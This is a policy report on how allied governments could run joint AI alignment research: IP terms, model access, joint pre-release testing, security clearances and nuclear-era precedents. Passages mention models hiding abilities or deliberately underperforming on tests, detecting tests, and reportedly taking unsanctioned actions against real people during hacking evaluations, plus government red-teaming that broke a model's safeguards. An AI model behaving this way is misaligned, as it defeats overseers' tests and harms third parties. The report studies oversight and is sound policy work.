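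AISI combined private ownership with open release in an earlier grant scheme for research on protecting society from AI risks. According to *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, from the AI Safety Institute (since renamed), recipients owned what they produced but had to make every reasonable effort to share their findings with the public. They also had to release software under an open-source licence unless the funder agreed otherwise in writing. Up to 30% of a grant could go to partners abroad. AISI left it to the British institution to arrange a collaboration agreement with those partners, and outside organisations that contributed money or help had to settle their rights with the applicants. A careless team could therefore have ended up with a contract that didn't cover ownership, as in the three-owner example.

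Some funders avoid setting ownership terms. Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the philanthropy prefers to make gifts through a simple letter, because a formal grant brings the usual clauses on intellectual property and other matters. The philanthropy also prefers to pay one lead institution, which passes money on to the others. This gets researchers started quickly, but leaves the lead institution to write the ownership terms.

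The IP annexes to US science agreements often divide rights by territory. Typically, each side takes the rights in its own country, and the partners decide separately on rights elsewhere. Neither government can then block the other at home, which would have prevented the deadlock in Britain. But a developer that serves users in thirty countries may need permission from several owners. Territorial division suits hardware, such as a reactor part, better than software, which a company may update everywhere on the same day.

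Google.org, Google's charitable arm, requires researchers it funds to share their results openly. In 2026 it joined Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, a British government research agency, in a call for research on the safety of interacting AI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google Funding Conditions* lists the terms for any project that takes Google.org's money. Researchers must release code and inventions within three months of creation under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change them, including commercially. They must release other works by the same deadline under a Creative Commons licence that requires only credit. They may not apply for patents, and they must make their data freely available, subject to privacy law.

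Three months from creation is a tight deadline, because researchers often write code long before they finish the paper and may have to release it while they are still checking the results. The listed conditions make no exception for dangerous material. A team that wrote a program to break a model's safeguards could have to publish it before the developer had fixed the flaw. Applicants can decline these terms and still compete for money from the other three funders, which makes the scheme much easier to defend. A joint government programme could copy the opt-out, but should probably start the three-month period only after a safety check.

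NIST handles ownership through a common agreement. Companies, universities and other organisations in its AI consortium work together on testing and measurement, and each signs a cooperative research agreement with NIST. Using the same agreement saves members from negotiating with hundreds of others. In May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium and widened its scope, so existing members have to sign an amendment. The amendment restricts them to one approved statement about the consortium and requires them to clear opinion pieces with NIST first. Foreign organisations may apply, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. However, NIST gives the current agreement template only to applicants who qualify, so an allied government cannot easily tell what its universities would be signing.

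### Getting a safety method into use

Of these rules, open release usually gets a method to developers fastest. Under the Google.org terms, developers worldwide can use a method no later than three months after its creation. Under the sample European clause, if at least one owner wants to license the method, a developer waits 45 days after the owners receive notice. Under Bayh-Dole, a university can license an invention immediately, or it can spend two years deciding whether to keep it and then negotiate with each developer in turn. An owner with a veto can make a developer wait until the patent expires.

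Patents and exclusive licences make more sense when turning a finding into a product is expensive. A drug company may not pay for trials if a competitor can copy the drug. Most alignment methods are much cheaper to adopt once the code exists, and a developer that already sells a model has reasons to make it behave well. An exclusive licence would leave every other developer's users unprotected. It might be justified for something that needs years of upkeep, such as a testing service, but a government could pay for the upkeep directly.

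The main objection to open release is that companies will not take part. A company that lends engineers to a joint project gives rivals the benefit of their work, and the published result may reveal something about how it trains its models. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show that companies take this risk seriously.

The evidence that companies would accept open terms is weak. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI belong to NIST's consortium, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*, and ANSI's *US AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) counted Anthropic among the members of the consortium's predecessor. Large developers will evidently sign a standard research agreement. But a company can join a consortium and contribute little, and Google.org's willingness to pay for open research is little evidence that Google would contribute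 its own methods.

Restrictive terms do better only if open terms drive away a large share of projects. If ten developers would use an open method but only three would get a licence to a restricted one, and all findings are equally valuable, open terms do better unless they drive away more than 70% of the projects. The assumption of equal value is the weak one, because the projects that companies abandon may be those that need their strongest models.

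Partners can meet much of the objection by treating background and foreground differently. The company keeps its model and training methods, and the project releases only the new tool. The US centre is already working with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for secure computation, on ways to test a model whose owner must keep it confidential, for example to protect intellectual property (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*). If that works, a company could take part in joint research without handing over much. The best default for allied governments then seems to be open release of the foreground, with exceptions for hazardous material.

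### Findings that AI systems produce

Patent law assumes a human inventor, but alignment research may soon have fewer human inventors. In the experiments in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), people chose the ten failures, the tests and the rules, and AI agents did most of the other work. Working in groups of five for up to 48 hours, the agents read the literature, proposed methods, wrote the code and used it to train small models. They proposed 1,601 methods in total.

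An American patent on one of these methods would be hard to defend. The US patent office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and allows only people as inventors. A person must have conceived the invention, which means having "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand". A general goal or a research plan is not enough. Asking agents to reduce deception and giving them a test for it looks very much like a general goal.

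A researcher who supplied the central idea would have a better claim. Chen and colleagues started 30 further runs from ideas that experienced researchers had written, and told the agents to implement each idea faithfully before improving on it. The researcher might count as the inventor if the final method was still recognisably theirs, but probably nobody would if the agents had replaced the idea, as their instructions allowed. The runs with human ideas did about as well as those without, so a programme that supplied ideas just to secure patents would not have improved performance.

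An applicant could name the researcher who ran the agents, since the USPTO generally presumes that the people on an application are the real inventors. That would be risky if anyone later challenged the patent. In the experiments, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method before it saw any results, and the system then locked the text. Those papers help people check the research, but they would also help a challenger show that an agent had the idea.

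Patent applicants often file in one country first and then claim that filing date in others. The USPTO will not accept the earlier date if the foreign application names an AI system as the only inventor. If it names both an AI system and a person, the American application must list only people, including at least one named in the foreign application. Allied partners should agree on the human inventors, if there are any, before any of them files.

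Copyright varies more between allies, and the same code could have an owner in Britain but not in the United States. American law requires a human author, so code that an agent wrote with little human involvement may have no protection there. A British statute of 1988 protects some computer-generated works that have no human author and gives the rights to whoever made the arrangements necessary to create them, though ministers have considered abolishing the rule.

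Weaker patents and copyright could encourage secrecy, because a trade secret does not need a human inventor. A company whose agents find a better way to detect deception may decide that it can protect the method only by keeping it secret. The usual argument that inventors need a reward is weaker here, because the agents are cheap to run. Chen and colleagues put the cost at about $4 an hour for each agent, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost less than $1,000, not counting the chips they trained models on.

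A joint programme can make publication a contractual duty, whether or not anyone owns the result. Participants would have to hand over the code, the data and the agents' descriptions of their methods, as well as anything patentable. The contract should also specify who may use the findings, because the usual rules may not settle this. If Britain wrote the tests, Canada paid for the computing and an American company supplied the agents, none of them would have conceived the invention in the patent office's sense. The company could still decide whether the other two used its agents again.

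## Access to models that companies own

Alignment researchers study models that belong to a few private companies, most of them American, and the strongest versions are often unreleased. A government with money, vetted staff and a good idea for an experiment can still need a company's permission to run it. Other joint research has differed in this respect. Physicists need expensive machines to study protons, but the protons have no owner, and allies that built weapons together usually controlled the designs or had paid the contractors who drew them up.

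### Levels of access

Anyone with an account can use a released model, which is enough to catch some misbehaviour. For instance, a researcher can set up tasks that reward lying and count how often the model lies. But the researcher can only reach the model through filters, so a good result may only mean that a filter worked. Companies also limit how many requests a customer can send, which can make rare misbehaviour hard to find. If a model sabotages one task in 10,000, a researcher needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

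A developer can also switch the filters off, or supply a "helpful-only" version that answers requests the public one would refuse. This helps a researcher tell whether a model is unable or unwilling to do something. A model that fails at sabotage may lack the skill, may be refusing, or may be hiding its ability. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that the reasoning a model writes before it answers can help distinguish these cases. However, the developer may have trained the helpful-only version differently, so its honesty is weak evidence of how the public one will behave.

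A model that behaves well in a test may be honest, or it may have detected the test, and its answers could look the same either way. Researchers can look for the difference by inspecting its activations, the numbers it computes as it works. If they can also retrain the model, they can check whether a correction lasts. If a little extra training brings deception back, the correction probably suppressed the behaviour without removing it. Researchers do not need a copy of the model for this work, because the company can run the experiments on its own machines and return the results.

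Researchers who have a model's weights can study the model without asking the company that owns it. They can also repeat an experiment after the company has retired the model, and the company can't see what they are looking for. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes practised joint testing on Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published. Their experts met weekly and ran three public benchmarks. NIST said the main purpose was to learn how to work together.

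Even with the weights, researchers can't tell which part of the training produced a behaviour. To find out, they need the training data and earlier versions of the model, which companies guard closely. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives a likely reason: an auditor with more access is closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch.

An agreement that promises "access" could mean any of these levels, for any length of time. AISI and Apollo Research, a British testing firm, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The EU's code of practice for AI developers requires "appropriate" access without specifying what counts as appropriate. Charnock and colleagues propose three standard packages, ranging from queries with minimal information to full inspection with comprehensive information. Allied governments could write one of these into a contract,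 along with a minimum number of days.

### What governments have obtained

AISI has tested models before their release since its first year, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that it has no legal power to demand them. The British government has published one of its agreements in full, the science and technology department's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). The memorandum promises AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. It runs for 36 months and is not legally binding, so AISI could do little if the company withdrew that access.

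AISI and Google DeepMind announced a separate research memorandum on the same day. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, by two of the company's staff (Isaac and Larter, 2025), describes shared access to proprietary models, data and ideas, and joint publications. The partners will study how to monitor a model's written reasoning, which is clearly alignment research. They will also study models that follow instructions correctly but harm the user's wellbeing, and the effects of AI on the economy. This agreement is closer to joint alignment research than the testing agreements are, but it is between one government and one company.

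The US centre signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them, and in May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements allow testing in classified facilities and let evaluators from other American agencies take part. But the administration did not disclose the detailed terms, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, so an ally cannot tell what the centre is free to share.

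Some of this access goes well beyond what customers get. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists prototypes of safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the models that monitor users among the things UK AISI received. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both governments models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, and direct access to its filters' scores. The companies wanted help preventing misuse, and they gave testers the access needed for that work. Neither document lists activations or weights, which researchers would want for many alignment questions.

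### The joint American and British tests

The two governments agreed in 2024 to develop tests together and exchange staff. Late that year, their institutes jointly tested two models before release. The first was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they tested on biology, hacking and software development. Both institutes also broke its safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests during a limited period of access, and they gave Anthropic their findings before the release.

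The American and British teams' hacking tests ranked the new model differently. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the model solved 32.5% of the American team's 40 public challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%, or one more challenge. The British team used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and the new model led by 36% to 29% on those at "apprentice" level. Differences this small may be noise, but a government that saw only one set of results could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. The British institute withheld its biology findings, so the published ones are all American.

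The second model was OpenAI's o1. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the institutes then called themselves, again ran separate tests, this time without a section on safeguards. They tested an early version that had trouble using software tools, so they had to adapt their own programs to get it working. It solved 45% of the 40 public hacking challenges at least once in ten attempts, while the best comparison model solved 35%. Experts from the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, helped review the transcripts. The institutes warned readers not to treat the results as showing whether the model was safe to release.

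Both exercises measured what the models could do or how easily users could misuse them, not whether the models were aligned. The terms would still suit alignment research fairly well. Two teams examined the same model by different methods and helped each other interpret the results, and each government could withhold its own sensitive findings. The short period of access would be a bigger problem, because a researcher who finds a suspicious pattern needs time to work out its cause.

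### A second permission from Washington

In spring 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. An official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems first. The official also gave a simpler reason, "Because they're American companies", according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

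The White House reversed its position about 17 days later, after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

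Giving American agencies earlier access makes some sense when a model is unusually good at hacking. For alignment research, though, a delay can defeat the purpose, since a flaw is easiest to fix before millions of people use the model. Britain could pass a law requiring developers to submit models for testing, but a company whose obligations under that law conflicted with a White House request might release its model in Britain later. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would prefer AISI to rely less on early access and do more work in areas such as verification.

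### Lending access to an ally

Suppose AISI finds signs of deception in an unreleased American model, and the Canadian institute wants to check the finding. AISI probably cannot give the Canadians a login, because permission to use a confidential model does not normally include permission to share it. The published memorandum with Google DeepMind does not mention allied researchers, and it could not give them an enforceable right of access even if it did, because it isn't binding.

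AISI may have more freedom to share what it learned. When the US centre signed its 2024 agreements, it planned to give the companies feedback "in close collaboration" with AISI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, so the companies knew from the start that the two institutes would share findings. A summary might be enough to warn the Canadians. They would need transcripts, which reveal more about the model, to check AISI's interpretation. They would need to run the model themselves to test a different explanation.

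Companies have good reasons to hesitate before sharing their models. A company that shares a model too freely could lose its trade-secret protection, and evaluators can learn a lot without seeing the weights. Charnock and colleagues note that the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal details of its size and design. Evaluators who work with several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Sharing also raises the risk of theft, because each new user is another person for a thief to target, and a stolen model without safeguards could help a criminal plan a cyberattack.

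The risk of liability became more concrete in August 2026, when AISI disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests. AISI said it had changed its procedures as a result (MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026)). If a Canadian guest had designed such a test, the victims might have had claims against two governments and an American company.

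The simplest way to share access is probably to bring in a visiting researcher. The Canadian institute could second someone to AISI to work on its computers and under its confidentiality rules. AISI should still ask the developer first, because their agreement may cover only permanent staff. The researcher's nationality can matter too. In June the American government briefly required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's most capable models, and at first the rule applied even to the company's own foreign employees, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains.

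A secure room at the company may be better for work on a model's internals. Charnock and colleagues point to precautions that other industries use, such as escorts, accounts that expire automatically and logs of what a visitor does. The sensitive data would never leave the building. However, the company would presumably check what the visitor took out, which could give it some influence over the findings.

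AISI could also run the Canadians' test for them and send back the scores. This works well when the questions are fixed in advance, but badly for exploratory research, in which each result suggests the next experiment. If AISI took two days to answer each request, an investigation with 30 rounds would last two months, and the model might be public long before then. Secure enclaves, sealed areas of a computer that keep both sides' data private, could let the Canadians work with the model directly, but the enclaves need to become more efficient for large computations.

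These arrangements protect secrets better than they settle who is liable for damage. The partners could agree that whoever designs a test pays for any damage it causes, and promise to cover the developer's losses. They should also negotiate access together, in one agreement that names the institutes allowed to take part and the level of access each will have. A developer short of staff might prefer this to five separate negotiations, and if it refused, the partners would know before they had spent money on the research.

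### Paying with credits

Companies sometimes offer access as a contribution to public research. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit that will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) gives the figures:

| Contributor | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
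| British government | £100 million | Public funding |
| OpenAI | £100 million | Computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million | Model credits, model access and technical support |

Two-thirds of the headline £300 million is an in-kind contribution, meaning equipment, staff, computing or model access instead of cash. In *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, Stan (2026) noted that the announcement gave no start date for the lab and no period for spending the government's £100 million. Google DeepMind will also collaborate on research and "look to provide" access to its models.

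Credits cost a company less than their face value if its prices include a profit. For example, if running the models cost 40% of the list price, £100 million of credits would cost the company £40 million. The lab can't pay a biologist with credits or spend OpenAI's credits on a competitor's model, but credits are useful to a lab that would have bought a lot of AI services anyway.

An alignment programme should value a gift of credits differently, because credits mostly buy more queries, while many alignment questions require access to the model's internals. A month of supervised access to activations might be worth more to researchers than £10 million in credits. Partners could list in-kind contributions separately from cash and describe the level of access each one includes.

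### When developers pay for the research that judges them

The Biosecurity Lab will mostly use its donors' products as tools, so the conflict of interest is fairly mild. It is more serious in alignment research, which may conclude that a donor's product is unsafe. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all support the Alignment Project, for example. A researcher who hopes for another grant may choose a less contentious topic or soften a conclusion without being asked.

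Access creates the same pressure even when no money changes hands. A university can replace a lost grant with another funder's money, but only Anthropic can provide an unreleased Claude. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. The British memorandum with Google DeepMind addresses conflicts of interest only in government purchasing, which matters because it also discusses offering the company's Gemini models to government departments. It includes no protection for an AISI researcher who has negative findings about Gemini.

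Limiting what developers can do after they give money or access makes more sense than refusing all their help, which would make researchers more independent but leave them with weaker models to study. Companies could pay into a shared fund without voting on grants, and commit to a fixed period of access that they may not shorten because of an unwelcome result. Researchers could register their main tests with a partner government before they start, so that the partner would notice if a finding went unreported. Each published study should state who paid, what access the researchers had and what they asked for but did not get.

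## Classified work and security clearances

Researchers cannot publish a full account of their funding and access when a government has classified the study. The US centre's agreements with developers already allow testing in classified facilities, and the UK and Canada plan to use Five Eyes channels for sensitive AI reports. An allied researcher who joins such work must follow the secrecy rules of at least two governments.

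### How information becomes secret

In the United States, information usually becomes secret when an authorised official classifies it. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the government must own or control the information, or it must come from work done by or for the government. It must also fall into a listed category, such as weapons, intelligence methods or scientific matters relating to national security. The official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would cause. Information is Confidential if disclosure would cause damage, Secret if it would cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it would cause exceptionally grave damage.

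Anyone who quotes or paraphrases a secret document must carry over its markings, so a paper about a new lie detector would become secret if it included one secret test question. Officials can also classify a collection of public facts if the combination reveals something new and damaging, such as which military contractor's model fails which safety test.

The order bars officials from classifying basic research that is "not clearly related to the national security" (section 1.7). Suppose a university team with a grant from the US centre finds a pattern in a model's activations that shows when the model is deliberately doing badly on a test. The team used public questions and the result concerns models in general, so the rule should protect the finding. An official could still object that a hostile state might use the pattern to train a model that evades American inspectors. Now that AI models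 can hack, officials could connect almost any finding about the strongest ones to national security, so the rule's protection depends heavily on how they interpret "clearly". The order also tells officials not to classify information when they have significant doubt about whether it needs to be classified.

The rule would not help if the same team found that a model in an air force network was hiding its hacking ability, because that finding would describe a weakness in a military system. Few people would want it published before the air force had dealt with the weakness.

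The requirement that a classified result be clearly related to national security is a weak limit, because the official who wants to classify the result also judges whether it meets the requirement. People authorised to hold the information can challenge the decision, but a researcher without a clearance cannot use that procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *"Sensitive But Unclassified" Information and Other Controls* describes the general policy for federally funded academic research: agencies should classify it if it poses a security threat and otherwise leave it unrestricted. Since 2001, however, agencies have added restrictive contract clauses and labels such as "sensitive but unclassified". A university should ask which of these apply before it accepts a grant.

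### How an ally gets access

Allies first have to match their classification levels. Secret and Top Secret correspond closely in the US and Britain, but Britain abolished its Confidential level in 2014 and generally protects an ally's Confidential material as Secret. Labels below Confidential match badly. The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership of the Five Eyes countries, once had an email system for sensitive unclassified documents. TTCP's *Policies, Organisation and Procedures in The Technical Cooperation Program* (2009) allowed documents equivalent to the American "For Official Use Only" on the system, but barred Australian, British and New Zealand users from sending anything marked Restricted.

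Partners can avoid some confusion by writing a classification guide before the project starts. The *International Cooperative Engagement Program for Polar Research Memorandum of Understanding* (2020) defines such a guide as a document that specifies the level of protection for project information, how to mark it and how long the protection lasts. A guide for an alignment project could, for example, classify test questions as Secret and leave the scoring method unclassified.

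A foreign researcher must then pass three tests to see a particular file:

- **Clearance.** The researcher's government, or sometimes the host's, must have vetted them to the right level.
- **Need to know.** They must need this file for their work. A Top Secret clearance does not entitle a researcher to read every Top Secret document.
- **Release by the originator.** The government that produced the information must agree to share it with the researcher's country.

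The US normally clears only its own citizens. It can give a foreign national with rare expertise limited access, but only to information it would release to that person's country. Investigators must also be able to check the person's previous ten years. A British researcher visiting an American laboratory would usually rely on a British clearance, which the British government confirms to the US government. Britain sometimes clears foreign nationals, but it generally looks for five years of UK residence for a Security Check, which gives access to Secret material, and ten for Developed Vetting, which covers Top Secret.

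Originator control can prevent a file from being shared even when everyone involved has a clearance. If AISI uses a secret American report in its own analysis, it needs American consent before it shows the parts based on that report to the Canadian institute. Under TTCP's rules, a country may release information it produced alone, but it needs the consent of every contributing country to release information produced jointly. Anything a host shows a visiting scientist also counts as information given to the scientist's government, so a host cannot use a secondment to share something informally.

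### What clearance times do to a one-year project

American contractors wait much longer for clearance than the British targets suggest. ClearanceJobs reports 197 days for a first Secret clearance and 243 for Top Secret. The investigation takes 97 of those 243 days and the decision that follows takes 126, so hiring more investigators would address less than half of the wait.

Britain aims to complete 85% of Security Checks within 25 days and 85% of Developed Vetting cases within 95 days, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting*. The vetting agency missed both targets in 2021–22, but the minister Jarvis (2025) reported in *Government Departments* that it had met its targets consistently since April 2024. In Australia, the Negative Vetting 1 clearance, which covers Secret material, has taken 70 days over the past year (AGSVA, 2026).

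| Clearance | Waiting time | Part of a one-year project left |
|---|---|---|
| US Secret, contractor | 197 days | 46% |
| US Top Secret, contractor | 243 days | 33% |
| UK Security Check | 25 days (target) | 93% |
| UK Developed Vetting | 95 days (target) | 74% |
| Australian Negative Vetting 1 | 70 days | 81% |

These figures are only roughly comparable, because the British agency can meet its target even if 15% of applicants wait longer. American figures also differ, and Jones explains in *DCSA Processing Times* that several official measures cover different parts of the process. Jones cites a government-wide average of 92 days for Secret clearances early in the 2026 fiscal year, and found that officials had first published it as 104.

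Suppose a one-year project at an American contractor has ten researchers, who all need Secret access. Three are Americans without clearances, three are British, and four come from countries with which the US does not share secrets. If the British researchers get a Security Check in 25 days and the US government takes another 30 days to accept it, they can work on the secret material for about ten months each. The Americans can work on it for five and a half months each, and the other four researchers cannot work on it at all. The project then has about 47 of its planned 120 person-months, or 39%. If the three Americans already had clearances, the total would be 67.

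Researchers can do open work while they wait for clearance. The Performance Accountability Council's *Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80% of people going through American vetting can start their jobs on a preliminary decision, although only about half of agencies supplied data. Being able to start a job does not necessarily mean being able to read secret files. The main American vetting agency's backlog grew from 98,000 investigations in January 2026 to more than 152,000 a few months later. Partners should therefore start vetting before the grant begins, or make the project longer than a year.

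### Secrecy orders on patents

A government can also make a private invention secret when someone applies to patent it. Under the American Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. An inventor who ignores it can lose the right to a patent and go to prison, though one who obeys can claim compensation. An AI company could receive an order even if the government had not funded its research.

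The British patent office can issue similar orders. Both countries also restrict filing abroad first, which complicates joint inventions. If researchers in London and California together invent a monitor that detects an AI agent attacking a military network, each country's law may require them to file there first. They would need one government's permission to file first in the other country, and should ask for it before filing in either.

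Under a 1960 NATO agreement, members keep one another's defence inventions secret when the owners apply for patents. The American and British defence ministries recognise that agreement in a research memorandum, *Treaties and Other International Acts Series 09-312*. A secret American application can therefore be filed in Britain and stay secret there, but Japan and Australia are outside NATO and need separate arrangements.

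Secrecy orders probably affect few alignment projects, because most researchers publish their methods without trying to patent them. The risk of such an order gives teams that want to keep their work open another reason not to seek patents.

### American and British nuclear research

British scientists worked on the American atomic bomb during the Second World War, and their government expected the partnership to continue. President Roosevelt had promised this to Churchill in a private memorandum in 1944, but Roosevelt died the next year and the promise did not bind his successor. When a British representative raised the memorandum in June 1945, American officials could not find their copy.

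The US Congress ended most of the cooperation with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created a category of "Restricted Data" for atomic secrets and barred officials from passing them even to Britain. Britain then developed its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. In 1949 the two governments discussed combining their programmes again, but the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in Britain who had spied for the Soviet Union, helped end the talks. *Public Law 235* (1951) let officials share some Restricted Data, though not weapon designs.

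The United States became more willing to share atomic secrets with Britain after autumn 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb. The United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement in July 1958. The US Code still requires an ally to make "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defence before the president shares certain atomic secrets with it. Britain got much more once it had something to trade. An ally that wants access to secret American alignment work may likewise do better by offering skilled evaluators or good tests than money alone.

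The 1958 agreement is public, and its articles cover most of what an agreement on secret research needs:

- **Articles II, III and III *bis*** set out what the countries may share: information, submarine propulsion technology, and nuclear materials and equipment. An alignment agreement would need to separate test results, software and model weights in the same way.
- **Article IV** deals with responsibility for use. Since 2024 each country has waived claims against the other over the use of what it receives. For alignment, that would settle who pays if a partner's test tool damages a government computer, but a company that the tool attacked could still sue.
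- **Article V** limits the purposes for which the recipient may use the material, and rules out the transfer of complete weapons.
- **Articles VI to VIII** require each country to protect what it receives, restrict it from passing secrets to other countries without authorisation, and commit both to agreed classification policies.
- **Article IX** covers intellectual property.
- **Article XI** defines the terms.
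- **Article XII** covers how the agreement ends and how the countries continue to protect shared information afterwards. They settle disagreements by talking to each other, with no court or arbitrator.

The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* describes the changes that Britain and the United States made in 2024. The agreement has no arbitrator, which would be risky for a small partner. If the United States stopped sharing something that Britain thought the agreement covered, Britain could only complain. But either government seems unlikely to let a foreign judge decide who may see its weapons secrets.

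Scientists do much of the work in joint working groups. In *Joint Working Groups*, an answer to Parliament, the defence minister Lewis Moonie listed 16, on subjects such as warhead physics, computing and nuclear counter-terrorism. The groups held about 200 meetings a year between 1998 and 2001, nearly two-thirds in the United States. At one meeting in Britain in October 2000, warhead physicists met visitors from all three American nuclear weapons laboratories. So secrecy does not have to prevent frequent scientific contact, at least between laboratories whose staff already have clearances.

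Every ten years, the countries used to renew the part of the agreement that covers transfers of materials and equipment. The amendment that took effect in November 2024 made that part permanent. Malcolm Chalmers of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, welcomed the change because no future American administration could use a renewal as leverage (RUSI's *US and UK plan indefinite extension of nuclear weapons co-operation pact*, 2024).

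Cooperation can vary even under a permanent agreement. *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) uses archive papers to argue that cooperation fluctuated after 1958. Governments still decide what to share under the agreement, much as the White House could briefly keep new AI models from AISI in September without ending any treaty.

### The Technical Cooperation Program

TTCP covers non-nuclear defence research and involves many more scientists. It grew out of a declaration by the American president and the British prime minister in October 1957. Canada joined almost immediately, Australia in 1965 and New Zealand in 1969.

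The programme has three levels. A senior defence science official from each country sits on the governing body, which makes its collective decisions unanimously. Below it, groups oversee broad fields such as sensors or chemical defence. Each group sets up panels of specialists for continuing work and temporary teams for particular problems. The national laboratories do most of the research and then share the results.

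TTCP has no common fund, and each country normally pays for its own part. In most joint work, the countries compare their national programmes, divide up a task and promise only their best efforts. TTCP (2004) explained on its website that the countries can sign a binding project arrangement if one country's withdrawal would cause the others major losses. The partners in such a project share its cost equitably, and their contributions can include equipment or existing research. When a scientist works in another country, the home government pays their salary and the host pays the costs of the work.

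Each country pays for its own work, so the countries don't have to argue about a shared budget every year. But a country can quietly do less when its budget is tight, and nobody else has money to fill the gap. Information exchange has to be roughly balanced across the whole programme over a reasonable period, so Canada can learn more than it contributes in one field and make up for it in another.

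TTCP normally handles material up to Secret, though the countries that supply Top Secret information can agree to share it. Each participating country gets a free licence to use the joint work's patents for defence. A university in one of the five countries can see TTCP information only if every participating country's representatives consent and the university signs a confidentiality agreement. A company from outside the five countries needs approval from senior officials in all five to take part. Sending equipment, which can include software, typically takes three to six months when the United States is involved. An alignment team that waited that long for each new version of a tool would mostly be testing old models.

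By 2009 TTCP had 80 panels, 1,200 scientists and engineers and 300 active strands of work, according to a presentation at the DMC Conference (2009). It is now called Five Eyes science and technology and involves more than 2,000 scientists, according to *Five Eyes science and technology* by Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory. The scientists produce technical reports, shared databases, common test methods and demonstrations. *Building an all-source analytics capability for coalition interoperability* (Bowman, 2018) describes one project that developed shared tools for intelligence analysts. In 2018 the five countries also tested uncrewed vehicles together in Australia.

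Most public accounts come from the participants, so it is hard to tell how much of this the countries would have done anyway. The best evidence of a problem also comes from participants. By 1971 TTCP had grown to 17 groups with 100 panels and working groups beneath them. Its members concluded that it was too large and that some of the work had only marginal value, and they cut it back in 1972. An alignment programme that charges nothing to join could grow similarly, so its members should agree from the start to close panels that produce little.

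### Whether to classify alignment findings

Some alignment findings are dangerous enough to classify, such as a method for removing the safeguards from a powerful downloadable model. Secrecy also lets governments contribute material they would otherwise withhold, such as tests built on knowledge of biological weapons. The nuclear working groups show that two allies can do secret research together for decades.

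The nuclear laboratories could build a large cleared workforce because they were the main employers in their field. Alignment researchers, by contrast, work mostly for companies and universities, and many are foreign nationals. As an invented example, suppose 100 people in the allied countries could do a particular project well. If half are foreign nationals who cannot get a clearance, and half of the rest will not accept vetting and limits on what they publish, only 25 remain. Those who refuse may include some of the best researchers, who can easily find other work.

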